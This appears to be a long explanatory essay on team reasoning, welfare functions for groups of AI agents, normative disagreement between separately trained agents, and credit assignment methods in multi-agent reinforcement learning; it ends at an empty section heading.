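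It is also unclear what a team reasoner should have done in some of these games. In one, the outcome with the highest average gives one player 2 and the other 5, while another outcome gives them 3 each. The researchers counted only the choice leading to 2 and 5 as team reasoning, so they would have missed anyone who thought as "we" but chose 3 each because she wanted both players to benefit as much as possible.

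Later tests have supported team reasoning more strongly. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, compared it with the level-1 rule, which is to play the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. The results favoured team reasoning in a coordination game where players could lose money as well as gain it. In the same year, Pulford and colleagues tested six theories on versions of the Centipede game, in which two players take turns to cooperate or stop. Only team reasoning and fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people decide by the gist of a situation, could explain the choices in every version.

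Bacharach's more exact predictions have done less well. In a 2012 study of Prisoner's Dilemmas and other two-player games, Butler found choices consistent with team reasoning in general. But the share of cooperative choices did not vary with *w*, the probability of thinking as "we", in the way Bacharach's model of circumspect team reasoning requires.

Karpus and Gold called the evidence for team reasoning "at best, mixed" in 2016, and newer results strengthen it only a little. Some people make choices that benefit the pair and that cognitive hierarchy theory can't explain, but no existing version of team reasoning predicts when they will. None of the experiments that Karpus and Gold reviewed tested how people come to think as "we", so they don't settle the disagreement between Sugden and Bacharach over whether people choose to. Karpus and Gold suggest asking people to explain their choices,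 or encouraging them to think as a group before a simple coordination game.

### Could team reasoners survive?

A team reasoner who cooperates with a defector does badly, and the defector does well. If people copy whoever is successful, or if successful people have more children, team reasoning might die out even though everyone would be better off with it.

*The long-term viability of team reasoning* (Amadae and Lempert, 2015) models a population of team reasoners and individual reasoners. Its members meet in random pairs and play one game, either Hi-Lo or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Team reasoners always pick high in Hi-Lo and always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Individual reasoners always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Hi-Lo they pick high with a fixed probability *h*, because individual reasoning doesn't tell them which equilibrium to choose. Whichever type earns more on average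 becomes more common in the next period.

The random pairing rules out two standard explanations of how cooperation survives. Cooperators can't benefit from meeting mostly each other, and groups of cooperators can't outcompete other groups.

In one of Amadae and Lempert's examples, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. In Hi-Lo, they each get 1 if both pick high, 0 if both pick low, and −1 if their choices differ. Individual reasoners pick high half the time.

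Suppose one individual reasoner enters a population of team reasoners. She gets 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and averages 0 in Hi-Lo, while the others get 1 in both. Her gain in the first game equals her loss in the second, so she does better than the others overall only if the population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma more than half the time.

A lone team reasoner among individual reasoners has a harder time. She gets −1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the others get 0. She averages 0 in Hi-Lo, where the others average −0.25 because they often fail to match. Her advantage in Hi-Lo is a quarter of her disadvantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so Hi-Lo must make up more than 80% of the games for her to do better than they do.

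When Hi-Lo makes up between 50% and 80% of the games, the outcome depends on the initial share of team reasoners. If Hi-Lo makes up 60% of the games, team reasoners take over when they start above about 56% of the population and die out when they start below that. A habit of team reasoning could therefore last once it is common but fail to spread from a few people.

### How badly do individual reasoners coordinate?

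These results depend heavily on *h*. Let *c* be what a player gives up by cooperating, and let *g* be the difference between matching on high and failing to match. A population of team reasoners can keep individual reasoners out if the share of Hi-Lo games is above

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *h*)*g*).

In the example, *c* is 1, *g* is 2 and *h* is 1/2, which gives the threshold of 50%. But 54 of 56 people chose high in the laboratory. If individual reasoners chose high that often, the threshold would rise to about 93%. If they always chose high, as level-1 players do, team reasoners would have no advantage to offset their losses in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

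Amadae and Lempert argue that individual reasoners would do worse outside the laboratory, where the payoffs are harder to read. They imagine two people who can each go hunting or stay at home and steal from the other. One stays at home because he expects to take the other's catch without a fight. The hunter resists, and both end up badly hurt. The thief thought he was in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but stealing was not in his interest. A team reasoner only has to see that the two of them do best if both hunt, so the same mistake about theft would not have changed her choice. The argument is plausible for some situations, but the model assumes that team reasoners judge correctly what is best for the pair.

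Individual reasoners can also keep team reasoners out by coordinating on the worse option. In the example, if individual reasoners pick high less than a third of the time, a few team reasoners can never spread, even when nearly every game is Hi-Lo, because they pick high and usually fail to match.

The hardest competitor for a team reasoner is a person who picks high in Hi-Lo and defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whom Amadae and Lempert call a flexible reasoner. She beats the team reasoner in any mix that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, unless switching between two ways of thinking lowers her payoff. When Amadae and Lempert add a penalty for switching, team reasoners win if the penalty is large enough and Hi-Lo is common enough. But they give no measurement of the penalty, and people seem to switch between cooperating and competing without much effort.

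Circumspect team reasoners are more robust. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone cooperator lowers the pair's total, they stop cooperating once individual reasoners are too common, which spares them further losses from cooperating. In such games they can always enter a population of individual reasoners, and the two types may coexist indefinitely.

### A simulated neighbourhood

Noichl and Marx put 100 simulated agents on a grid, where each plays only with its direct neighbours. The games are a mix of Hi-Lo, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The team reasoners are circumspect, but they aren't given *w*. They try different values and keep the ones that have recently earned high payoffs. An agent doesn't know which neighbour it has just played, so it can't reward or punish a particular neighbour.

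In the first set of simulations, the other agents don't learn. They defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and choose at random in the other two games. Team reasoners do better than these agents when coordination games are common and worse when the Prisoner's Dilemma is common, which largely agrees with Amadae and Lempert's results.

Noichl and Marx thought this comparison was unfair because only the team reasoners could learn, so they let the individual reasoners estimate *w* as well. These agents still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they now played exactly as team reasoners do in Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt, and the team reasoners' advantage disappeared. Individual reasoners who can learn are in effect flexible reasoners who switch without penalty.

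Noichl and Marx still found that all agents earned more on average when more of them were team reasoners, as long as the mix of games included some Prisoner's Dilemmas. Whether this helps team reasoners survive depends on how selection works. If agents survive by earning more than their neighbours, individual reasoners will probably win. If they only have to earn some minimum amount, team reasoners may do well, because they make it easier for everyone to reach it. The simulation doesn't test this, since the share of each type stays fixed during a run.

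Other models give conflicting answers about whether team reasoning can last. Ade and Roy (2023) trace the conflict to four modelling choices: what selection acts on, what counts as success for a team reasoner, which stage of decision-making the model covers, and which games the population plays. The models show that team reasoning could survive among people, but showing that it did would require evidence about those choices.

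The pie experiments suggest where to look for such evidence. Team reasoning has an advantage only where individual reasoners fail to coordinate, and Hi-Lo is a poor example because level-1 players solve it easily. In one pie game, one slice pays 9 to the first player and 10 to the second, another pays the reverse, and the odd slice pays 9 to each. Two level-1 players each choose the slice that pays them 10, so they never match, but most people chose the odd slice. If everyday life contains many problems like this one, and few in which a partner gains by defecting, the benefits of team reasoning could outweigh its costs.

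## What should the group aim at?

The group's goal is obvious in Hi-Lo but debatable in other games. In the game where Colman and colleagues may have missed some team reasoners, one outcome gave the players payoffs of 2 and 5, and another gave them 3 each. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the worse-off player. Designers of a group of AI agents have to decide which outcome the group should prefer before asking whether the agents can reach it.

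Some theorists of team reasoning give the team a payoff function of its own, as if it were one person. Others hold that a team acts for the benefit of each member, so an outcome in which a member loses more than she gains can't be the team's goal.

### A payoff function for the team

Bacharach took the first view. According to Gold, he required at a minimum that the team's function rank Pareto improvements higher, so that outcome *x* ranks above outcome *y* if every member gets at least as much from *x* and at least one gets more. In Hi-Lo, this requirement ranks the outcome where both players choose Hi first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection but doesn't determine how it ranks against one-sided defection, which is also Pareto optimal.

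A complete welfare function has to rank such outcomes too. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists four welfare functions that economists often use. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the expected payoffs of two players, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ what they get if they fail to agree.

- The *utilitarian* function is the total, *V*₁ + *V*₂. Maximizing the average comes to the same thing.
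- The *egalitarian* function is the smaller of the two gains, *V*₁ − *d*₁ and *V*₂ − *d*₂.
- The *Nash* function is the product of the gains, (*V*₁ − *d*₁)(*V*₂ − *d*₂).
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule selects the Pareto-optimal outcome at which the players' gains are in the same proportion as the largest gains each could hope for.

Bacharach often used the average in his examples. But he also suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that people who know nothing about each other except the payoffs would build a principle of fairness like Nash's into the team's goal.

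All four rules are impartial, meaning it makes no difference which player is called player 1. They differ on three other properties that seem desirable, and none has all three.

The first is that multiplying all of one member's payoffs by the same number should not change the choice. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules have this property. The other two lack it because they treat a unit of payoff as worth the same to everyone. Suppose a researcher who shares a token budget rates all her jobs ten times as high as before. She gets more of the budget if the group maximizes the total, but not if it maximizes the product. Even with the product, she might still gain by lying about how her jobs compare with each other.

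The second property is that a new option should not change how the team ranks two old ones. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks this property because it depends on each member's highest possible payoff, which a new option can change. The third is that raising the available payoffs should never leave a member worse off. Neither the total nor the product has this property. For example, a team that maximizes the total prefers payoffs of 4 and 1 to payoffs of 2 and 2. If the second outcome improves to 2 and 4, the team switches to it, and the first member's payoff drops from 4 to 2.

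### When one member pays for the rest

Maximizing the total can also leave a member worse off than it would be without the team. Suppose two agents each get 0 if they stay out of any joint project. One project would give 10 to the first agent and −1 to the second, and another would give 1 to each. A team that maximizes the total chooses the first project, with a total of 9 rather than 2, and the second agent gets −1 instead of 0. The egalitarian function selects the second project because its lowest individual reward is 1, compared with −1 for the first. The Nash function also selects the second project, because its product of gains is 1, compared with −10 for the first.

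In *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests*, Karpus and Radzvilas (2014) use this kind of case to argue against the average as a team's goal. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate, but if the first player defects while the second cooperates, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. The average is highest when the second player lets herself be exploited. In another of their games, the outcome with the highest average pays 10 and 1, but they think a team would aim for a different outcome that pays each player 4. They compare their objection to the familiar complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by letting one person's gain make up for another's loss. They also doubt that anyone would join a team of strangers that offered her nothing.

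People sometimes sacrifice themselves for a group, and Gold notes that the theory can explain this if the group aims at the total payoff. Karpus and Radzvilas reply that a person who wants to help those she loves already has that wish included in her own payoffs. This reply works well enough for parents and friends, but it is less convincing for a soldier who would never have thought of dying for these particular people before he came to see them as "us".

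For designed agents, much depends on what happens after the choice. If the first agent can hand over 5.5 of its 10, each ends up with 4.5, and both prefer the first project. Karpus and Radzvilas exclude this by treating payoffs as final, after any sharing. Taking turns can have the same effect. If the agents face this choice many times and each gets the lower payoff half the time, maximizing the total gives each an average of 4.5 per choice, compared with 1 from the safer project.

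The sacrifice objection is therefore strongest when the same member keeps losing and nobody compensates her. That could easily happen with the token budget. If the budget always goes to the most valuable jobs, a researcher whose jobs are worth slightly less than her colleagues' might get nothing done on any night.

### Mutual benefit

Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, argues that promoting the common interests of a team's members is different from promoting the interest of the team as a single entity, and he wants a theory of the first. His baseline is each player's *maximin* payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. Each of her strategies has a worst possible payoff, and her maximin payoff is the highest of these. In a two-player game, a combination of strategies is *mutually beneficial* if both players get more than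 their maximin payoffs.

Sugden applies this to a Trust Game. Player A can hold on to his money, which leaves both players with 0, or send it to player B, which makes it grow. B can then return a share, so that each gets 2, or keep everything, so that A gets −1 and B gets 5. The total is 4 in both cases, so a team that cared only about the total would be indifferent to whether B betrayed A. Only sending and returning is mutually beneficial, because A can guarantee himself 0 by holding.

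With more than two players, the group needs a stronger condition than everyone beating the baseline. Sugden imagines three drivers stuck in a snowdrift. Clearing the road costs 6, which those who dig share equally, and is worth 4 to each driver. If all three dig, each gets 2. If only two dig, they get 1 each and the third gets 4. All three still do better than the 0 each could guarantee herself by waiting, but the two who dig gain nothing from the third. Sugden therefore also requires that every subgroup benefit from the participation of the rest, which is true when all three dig but not when only two do.

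A more obvious baseline would be the outcome selfish players would reach. Sugden rejects it because of cases like buying bread. A customer who ran off without paying would probably regret it, so self-interest is enough to make both sides complete the sale. The sale therefore brings no gain over selfish play, yet the baker and the customer clearly both benefit from it, and Sugden thinks they can both intend that mutual benefit.

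The maximin baseline can itself be too low. If one agent could spend a whole shared budget before the others acted, the others could not guarantee themselves anything, and a plan that finished one trivial job for each of them could count as mutually beneficial. Sugden also allows the baseline to be what each player can *rightfully* secure, such as the goods she owns before trading. A designer could follow this by reserving a share of the budget for each agent. Sugden requires that everyone gain something but does not otherwise address whether the division is fair.

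His test only sorts outcomes into those that pass and those that fail, so it can't choose between the two ways of matching in Hi-Lo. Karpus and Radzvilas later proposed a measure that ranks outcomes, which Karpus and Gold describe. It rescales each player's payoffs so that her worst outcome in the game counts as 0 and her best as 100. The mutual benefit of an outcome is then the smallest gain that any player makes over her baseline:

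benefit = the minimum, over all players, of (rescaled payoff − rescaled baseline).

With maximin baselines, Hi-Lo scores 100 for both high and 50 for both low, so the measure selects high.

This is the egalitarian function applied to rescaled payoffs, so the two families of answer are closer than they appear. They disagree mainly about whether a team may ever leave a member below her baseline.

### Could each agent simply care about fairness?

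A designer still has to choose a goal for the group even if each agent is fair-minded. As the Hi-Lo examples showed, altruism and a dislike of inequality leave both equilibria in place. Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, proves this for whole classes of motives.

One class of motives covers any player who, among outcomes that pay everyone equally, prefers those in which everybody gets more. In Hi-Lo, such a player won't leave the low equilibrium on her own. A second class covers any player who cares about a weighted mix of her own payoff, her partner's payoff and a dislike of inequality. If her weights make high a best reply to high, they also make low a best reply to low. Duijf obtains a similar result for motives based on kindness, as in a model by the economist Matthew Rabin.

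Sugden finds a different problem with kindness in the Trust Game. In Rabin's model, a player is kind when she gives something up to help the other. If A is certain that B will return a share, sending the money costs A nothing and so isn't kind. B then has no kindness to repay and keeps the money. So if both players are motivated by kindness, they can't both be certain that A will send the money and B will return a share.

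Most team reasoning theorists have concluded that no credible change to the payoffs could replace team reasoning. Duijf disagrees and offers one that works. Each player maximizes

γ × (her own payoff) + δ × (the best team payoff that her own action leaves possible),

where γ and δ measure how much she cares about each part. Suppose her partner in Hi-Lo picks low. If she picks high, she gets nothing herself, but her action was compatible with a team payoff of 2, so her score is 2δ. If she picks low, her score is γ + δ. She therefore picks high even against a partner who picks low, as long as δ is greater than γ.

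In the first Prisoner's Dilemma, if the team's payoff is the players' total, the team can still reach 6 when a player cooperates but at most 4 when a player defects. Cooperation is then the better choice, whatever the partner does, if 2δ is greater than γ. In the milder version, the team can still reach 5 when a player defects, and δ has to be more than 2.5 times γ for cooperation to be better whatever the partner does.

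The motive is unusual because it values the same result differently depending on how it was reached. When the players mismatch in Hi-Lo, both get 0, but the one who picked high is more satisfied. The designer also still has to choose a goal, because the second term needs a team payoff. Duijf uses the total for the Prisoner's Dilemma and acknowledges that it may require self-sacrifice. The general proof, which covers players who care only about the second term, also assumes that exactly one combination of actions is best for the team. The team payoff can include fairness, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give it.

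### One game, three reasonable answers

Stastny and colleagues use a small game in which this decision matters. Two players each choose between two actions. If both take the first action, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both take the second, they get 2 each, and if they choose different actions, they get nothing. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria and Pareto optimal, but player 1 prefers the first and player 2 the second. Stastny and colleagues call a game like this a *bargaining problem*.

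The players could also agree to toss a fair coin that both can see, which would give them 3 and 1.5 on average. The table shows the results of applying four rules to these options, where each player gets 0 if they fail to agree.

| Rule | Both take the first action (4, 1) | Both take the second action (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5 on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Worse-off player's payoff | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
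| Product of gains | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |
| Smallest rescaled gain | 50 | 50 | **75** |

Only a fair coin maximizes the product. If the players take the first action with probability *p*, player 1 expects 2 + 2*p* and player 2 expects 2 − *p*. The product is 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at 4.5 when *p* is 1/2. The last row is Karpus and Radzvilas's measure, extended here to average payoffs. Without a coin, the measure can't distinguish between the two equilibria.

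Sugden's baseline doesn't separate the two equilibria either. Each player risks getting 0 whichever action she takes, so each has a maximin payoff of 0, and both equilibria give each player more than that. Letting the players randomize raises the baselines to 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2, but both equilibria still give each player more. Sugden wouldn't see this as a failure, because his team reasoners follow whichever mutually beneficial practice they have reason to expect from each other. People who have dealt with each other before may well have such a practice, but two agents from different companies may not have one when they first meet.

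The total and the worse-off rule select different equilibria here only because they compare one player's units with the other's. If player 1's payoffs are halved, the equilibria give the players 2 and 1, or 1 and 2. The game is then symmetric, and each rule ranks the two equilibria equally. A designer who doubts that payoffs are comparable across principals therefore has a good reason to prefer the coin. But the players must see the same coin and have agreed to obey it. If each tosses her own, they mismatch half the time, and their average payoffs in the original game fall to 1.5 and 0.75.

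Welfare functions exclude some demands. Stastny and colleagues give an example with two equilibria. In the first, player 1 gets 15 and player 2 gets 10; in the second, they get 1 and 11. Player 2 prefers the second, but no impartial welfare function would select it, because the total is lower, the payoffs are less equal and the worse-off player gets less. Cases are difficult when each side can cite a respectable principle for the outcome it prefers.

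### What happens when agents train on different rules?

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when two principals train their agents separately, each with a reasonable welfare function, and the agents then meet. They call a clash between such functions *normative disagreement*.

They used two learning methods. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), each agent accounts for how its own behavior will change what its partner learns next. The designer doesn't specify a welfare function, but the pair may end up acting as if it had one. In *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, the designer does specify a welfare function. The method trains a cooperative policy that maximizes this function and a punishment policy that hurts the partner. The agent cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes for a time.

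The agents played four games. Two of them, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin she collects but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of her color, so both do best if each collects only her own color.

The other two were bargaining problems. The first was the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, played repeatedly. The second was a new version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. Players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching color can collect a disagreement coin. The total payoff is highest if the players always go for the cooperation coin. A welfare function that also penalizes inequality lets the disadvantaged player occasionally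 take a disagreement coin without retaliation.

The researchers compared pairs that had trained together with pairs that had trained apart. They scored each pair using whichever welfare function rated it highest, so a pair could get full marks by doing well on either one. A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed.

In the two social dilemmas, agents that had trained apart usually still cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they shared a welfare function, and much worse if they didn't. In the repeated matching game, LOLA agents from different training pairs often failed to match, even though nobody had given them conflicting goals, because some pairs had learned one equilibrium and some the other.

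The evidence from LOLA in the new Coin Game is less clear. Nearly all the agents learned fairly egalitarian behavior, and the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the highest total payoff as utilitarian. The two groups behaved similarly, so it is unsurprising that mixing them caused little extra failure. The tit-for-tat agents are the better test because the researchers chose their welfare functions.

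These agents failed in two ways. In the matching game, each kept playing its own preferred action. Neither saw the other's choice as defection or had any other way to respond to it. In the new Coin Game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

### Agents that can change their minds

Stastny and colleagues then gave each tit-for-tat agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from its set. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent draws again from its set. It punishes only if the partner's behavior looks like real defection. They call such agents *norm-adaptive*.

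The table shows the scores in the new Coin Game. "Total" is the utilitarian function, and "equality" is the one that penalizes inequality.

| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts total only | Second agent accepts equality only | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed in only one of the nine pairings. The agents scored 0.12 when the first accepted only the total and the second only equality, but 0.92 with the roles reversed. This is probably because equality requires the player who gains more to tolerate the other taking an extra coin. If the advantaged player would tolerate this but the other never takes the coin, they have no conflict. Disagreement about principles therefore does harm when each side holds the principle that suits it. Principals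 who choose for themselves would be expected to choose that way.

One flexible agent was enough to prevent the collapse. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the second agent would accept either function, and to 0.91 when only the first would. In the repeated matching game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable function in common.

But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. Suppose player 1 in the matching game will accept either rule, and player 2 insists on maximizing the worse-off player's payoff. They settle on 2 each, and player 1 gives up the 4 it could have had. If player 1 insists on its preferred rule instead and player 2 is flexible, player 2 gets 1 rather than 2. If both insist, they get nothing. Each principal would therefore like to send a stubborn agent to meet a flexible one, but would prefer to send a flexible agent if the other side's is stubborn.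 This means the principals face another bargaining problem when they choose which kind of agent to send.

Better engineering can't fully remove this trade-off. Suppose two agents each insist on their preferred equilibrium. Player 1 can't get more than 2 from a partner committed to the second equilibrium. If it could, it would gain by deviating, so the second equilibrium would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can't get more than 1. Stastny and colleagues conclude that to exceed such limits against a range of partners, an agent must give up equilibrium play, which makes it exploitable. Without some way to coordinate, the agents can end up far below the limits. Stastny and colleagues prove that if both agents respond to any departure with permanent punishment, a disagreement can leave them punishing each other indefinitely.

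The experiments were deliberately simple. The agents knew each other's rewards, which real principals may have reasons to hide. The researchers wrote both the list of welfare functions and the procedure for switching between them. As a next step, they suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use.

Language-model agents can at least hold that discussion, but the token-budget simulations by Paliskara and colleagues didn't require it, because total value was the only measure of success. A follow-up could test this more closely by instructing one researcher's agent to maximize the value of the night's work and another's to make sure everyone gets something done, then checking whether the two agree on a plan before the budget runs out.

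## Does giving every agent the same reward make them a team?

Agents trained on different welfare functions can fail to cooperate even when each function is reasonable. A designer who controls the whole group can prevent this by giving every agent the same reward, so they all pursue one goal. Each agent still has to learn how to act from a reward that also depends on what the others did.

In each outcome of a *common-payoff game*, such as Hi-Lo, all players get the same payoff. They therefore rank all outcomes identically, and nobody gains by misleading anyone. The welfare functions that gave different answers in the bargaining problem now give the same one, because the outcome with the highest total is also the best for the worst-off player. That outcome is always a Nash equilibrium, since no player can raise the common payoff, and so her own, by deviating from it.

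The designer still has to choose how to calculate the shared reward. In *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, four simulated foragers collect food on a grid, and all four receive the group's minimum, mean or maximum as their reward. Suppose they collect 8, 4, 4 and 0 units, so the minimum is 0, the mean is 4 and the maximum is 8. If the best forager gives one unit to the worst, the minimum rises to 1, the mean stays at 4 and the maximum falls to 7, so only the minimum rule rewards the gift.

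### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a common reward

Suppose the designer replaces each player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the pair's total.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with milder defection | 6 | 4 | 5 |

In the first game, rewarding both agents with the total removes the temptation to defect on a cooperator. Cooperating is also better against a defector, because it yields 4 instead of 2. Cooperating is therefore the best choice whatever the partner does, and an agent can learn it without predicting what its partner will do.

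In the milder game, a player whose partner defects gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as is mutual cooperation. The players still have to coordinate, because cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates more than a third of the time.

The general condition uses four payoffs. Let *R* be what each player gets if both cooperate and *P* what each gets if both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. Sharing the total makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does exactly when

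2*R* > *T* + *S* > 2*P*.

The right-hand inequality means that a lone cooperator raises the total. If a lone cooperator lowers it, as in the milder game, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The left-hand inequality means that a second cooperator raises the total further. It fails in the game that Karpus and Radzvilas used to argue against the average, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, and one-sided defection gives the defector 5 and the cooperator 0. The pair then does best if one agent cooperates and the other defects, but the common reward gives them no way to decide who does which.

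Totals also leave two equilibria in the Stag Hunt, so learners with a shared reward can still miscoordinate.

### Noise from teammates

Even when a shared reward favors the right action, an agent can have trouble learning to choose it. Suppose an agent can work, which adds 1 to the team's result, or idle, which adds nothing. Its teammates add 0 or 10 with equal probability, regardless of what the agent does. Under a shared reward, the agent receives 1 or 11 when it works and 0 or 10 when it idles. Working is better by 1 on average, but the agent will sometimes get 10 for idling and only 1 for working. It needs many episodes to distinguish the effect of its own action from the variation in its teammates' results.

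*Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the group's result. When it goes badly, a team can end up with *lazy agents*, which contribute little while their teammates do the work.

Researchers often call this free-riding, but the comparison with people can mislead. An agent that receives the full common reward, with nothing deducted for its own effort, has no incentive to idle, because idling lowers its own reward by 1 too. It idles because it has not yet learned that working raises its reward. The incentive changes if the agent receives only a share of the proceeds and its own effort is deducted from its reward. In a team of ten that splits the proceeds equally, work that adds 1 to the total returns 0.1 to the agent, so the agent does better by idling if the deduction for that work is 0.2. Less noisy feedback would help the first agent start working,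 but the second would only learn to idle sooner.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) shows that giving every agent the shared reward moves each policy in the right direction on average, but each update also includes noise from all the other agents. Agents can therefore learn despite poor credit assignment, but they need more data.

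### What would the team have achieved without this agent?

The *difference reward* removes the teammates' luck by comparing the group's result with what it would have been without the agent:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(all agents) − *G*(all agents except *i*),

where *G* is the group's result. In the example above, the teammates' 0 or 10 appears in both terms and cancels. The agent gets 1 whenever it works and 0 whenever it idles. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so it cannot change which action is better on average.

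Difference rewards may not add up to the team's reward when agents' contributions depend on each other. Suppose two agents each find the same bug, and finding it is worth 1. The team would still have found it if either agent were removed, so both get 0. If fixing the bug is also worth 1 but takes both agents, removing either one loses that value, so both get 1 although the team earned only 1 in total. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that once agents interact, no single number per agent can account for the value of every possible subgroup.

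This matters less for training than for dividing a payment, since training signals don't have to add up to the total. A designer who wants them to add up can use the *Shapley value*, which is the average of what an agent adds when it joins the team, taken over every possible joining order. It gives each agent 1/2 in both bug examples. But calculating it exactly means evaluating every possible subgroup, and the number of subgroups doubles with each extra agent. Nine agents form 512, counting the empty one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the method as intractable at the team sizes used in industry.

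A simpler idea is to reward only the agent whose work the team uses. Ben-Gal and Tong show the problem with an example in which two agents answer a question and a router picks the first agent's answer 80% of the time. If both answers are right, the team would do equally well without the first agent, but that agent still receives an average reward of 0.8. If only the second agent is right, the first lowers the team's expected score from 1 to 0.2, yet it receives 0 instead of a penalty. Agents trained this way learn to get selected, even when that takes reward from a better teammate.

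### Learning to estimate contributions

Rerunning a task without each agent is expensive, so researchers developed ways to learn the contributions instead. *Value decomposition*, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, works as follows:

1. Each agent has a network that scores its own possible actions, given what it observes.
2. During training, the algorithm adds up the scores of the actions the agents chose and treats the sum as a prediction of the team's future reward.
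3. It compares this prediction with the reward the team receives and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error.
4. When the agents act, each takes its own highest-scoring action. Because the prediction is a sum, these separate choices also maximize the predicted team reward.

This works in the first Prisoner's Dilemma, where scores of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting give the correct totals of 6, 4 and 2. No scores can produce the milder game's totals of 6, 4 and 5, because if one defection lowers the sum by 2, a second must too. QMIX, a successor, replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when an agent's score rises. It can represent more games, but not the milder game, because each agent's better action there depends on what its partner does.

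*Counterfactual baselines* keep the idea of the difference reward but replace removing the agent with changing its action. The best-known method is COMA, by Foerster and colleagues (2018):

1. During training, a network called a critic sees what every agent did and estimates the team's future reward for any combination of actions.
2. For one agent at a time, the algorithm holds the others' actions fixed and asks the critic about each action that agent could have taken.
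3. It averages these estimates, weighting each by how likely the agent was to take that action.
4. It subtracts this average from the estimate for the action the agent did take, and trains the agent on the result.

Suppose an agent in the milder Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates half the time. If its partner has just cooperated, the shared reward is 6 when the agent cooperates and 4 when it defects. The average is 5, so cooperating gets a credit of +1 and defecting gets −1. If its partner has just defected, the shared reward is 4 when the agent cooperates and 5 when it defects. The average is 4.5, so cooperating gets −0.5 and defecting gets +0.5. The credit is correct in both cases, but it pushes the agent towards whatever its partner did, so it doesn't guarantee that the pair reaches the better equilibrium.

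Garrido-Merchán matches the counterfactual baseline to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from economics, which charges each participant for the effect of their presence on everyone else.

These remedies have proved less necessary than their inventors expected. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) cites two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which agents trained on only the team reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, matched the specialized methods on benchmarks based on the video game StarCraft.

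### Help that nobody sees

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a small task in which the specialized methods did worse than acting at random. Two agents on a grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets another 1 if both doors are open. To earn that shared reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

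An agent gains nothing by keeping the key once its own door is open, so selfishness is not the obstacle. Yet all nine algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tested earned the collective reward less often than agents acting at random. Agents trained with value decomposition stopped dropping the key altogether. COMA's agents still dropped it occasionally, but the counterfactual baseline made their training unstable.

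Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Agents did better when told what they had just done, but only if they were trained with a plain policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. With this information, they earned the collective reward far more often than chance, though results varied widely between runs. In the 2026 version, Malenfant and Richards describe a correction based on how each agent's learning affects the other, which made success more consistent without giving an agent access to its partner's policy.

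This tiny task shows that a critic trained on every agent's results can learn the wrong value for a helpful act when the reward comes late, and only if the partner has already learned to use that act. It doesn't show that the specialized methods are bad in general. Sharing a codebase may have the same structure, since an agent that leaves a file in good order rarely finds out who benefited.

### Sharing with everyone or with a few

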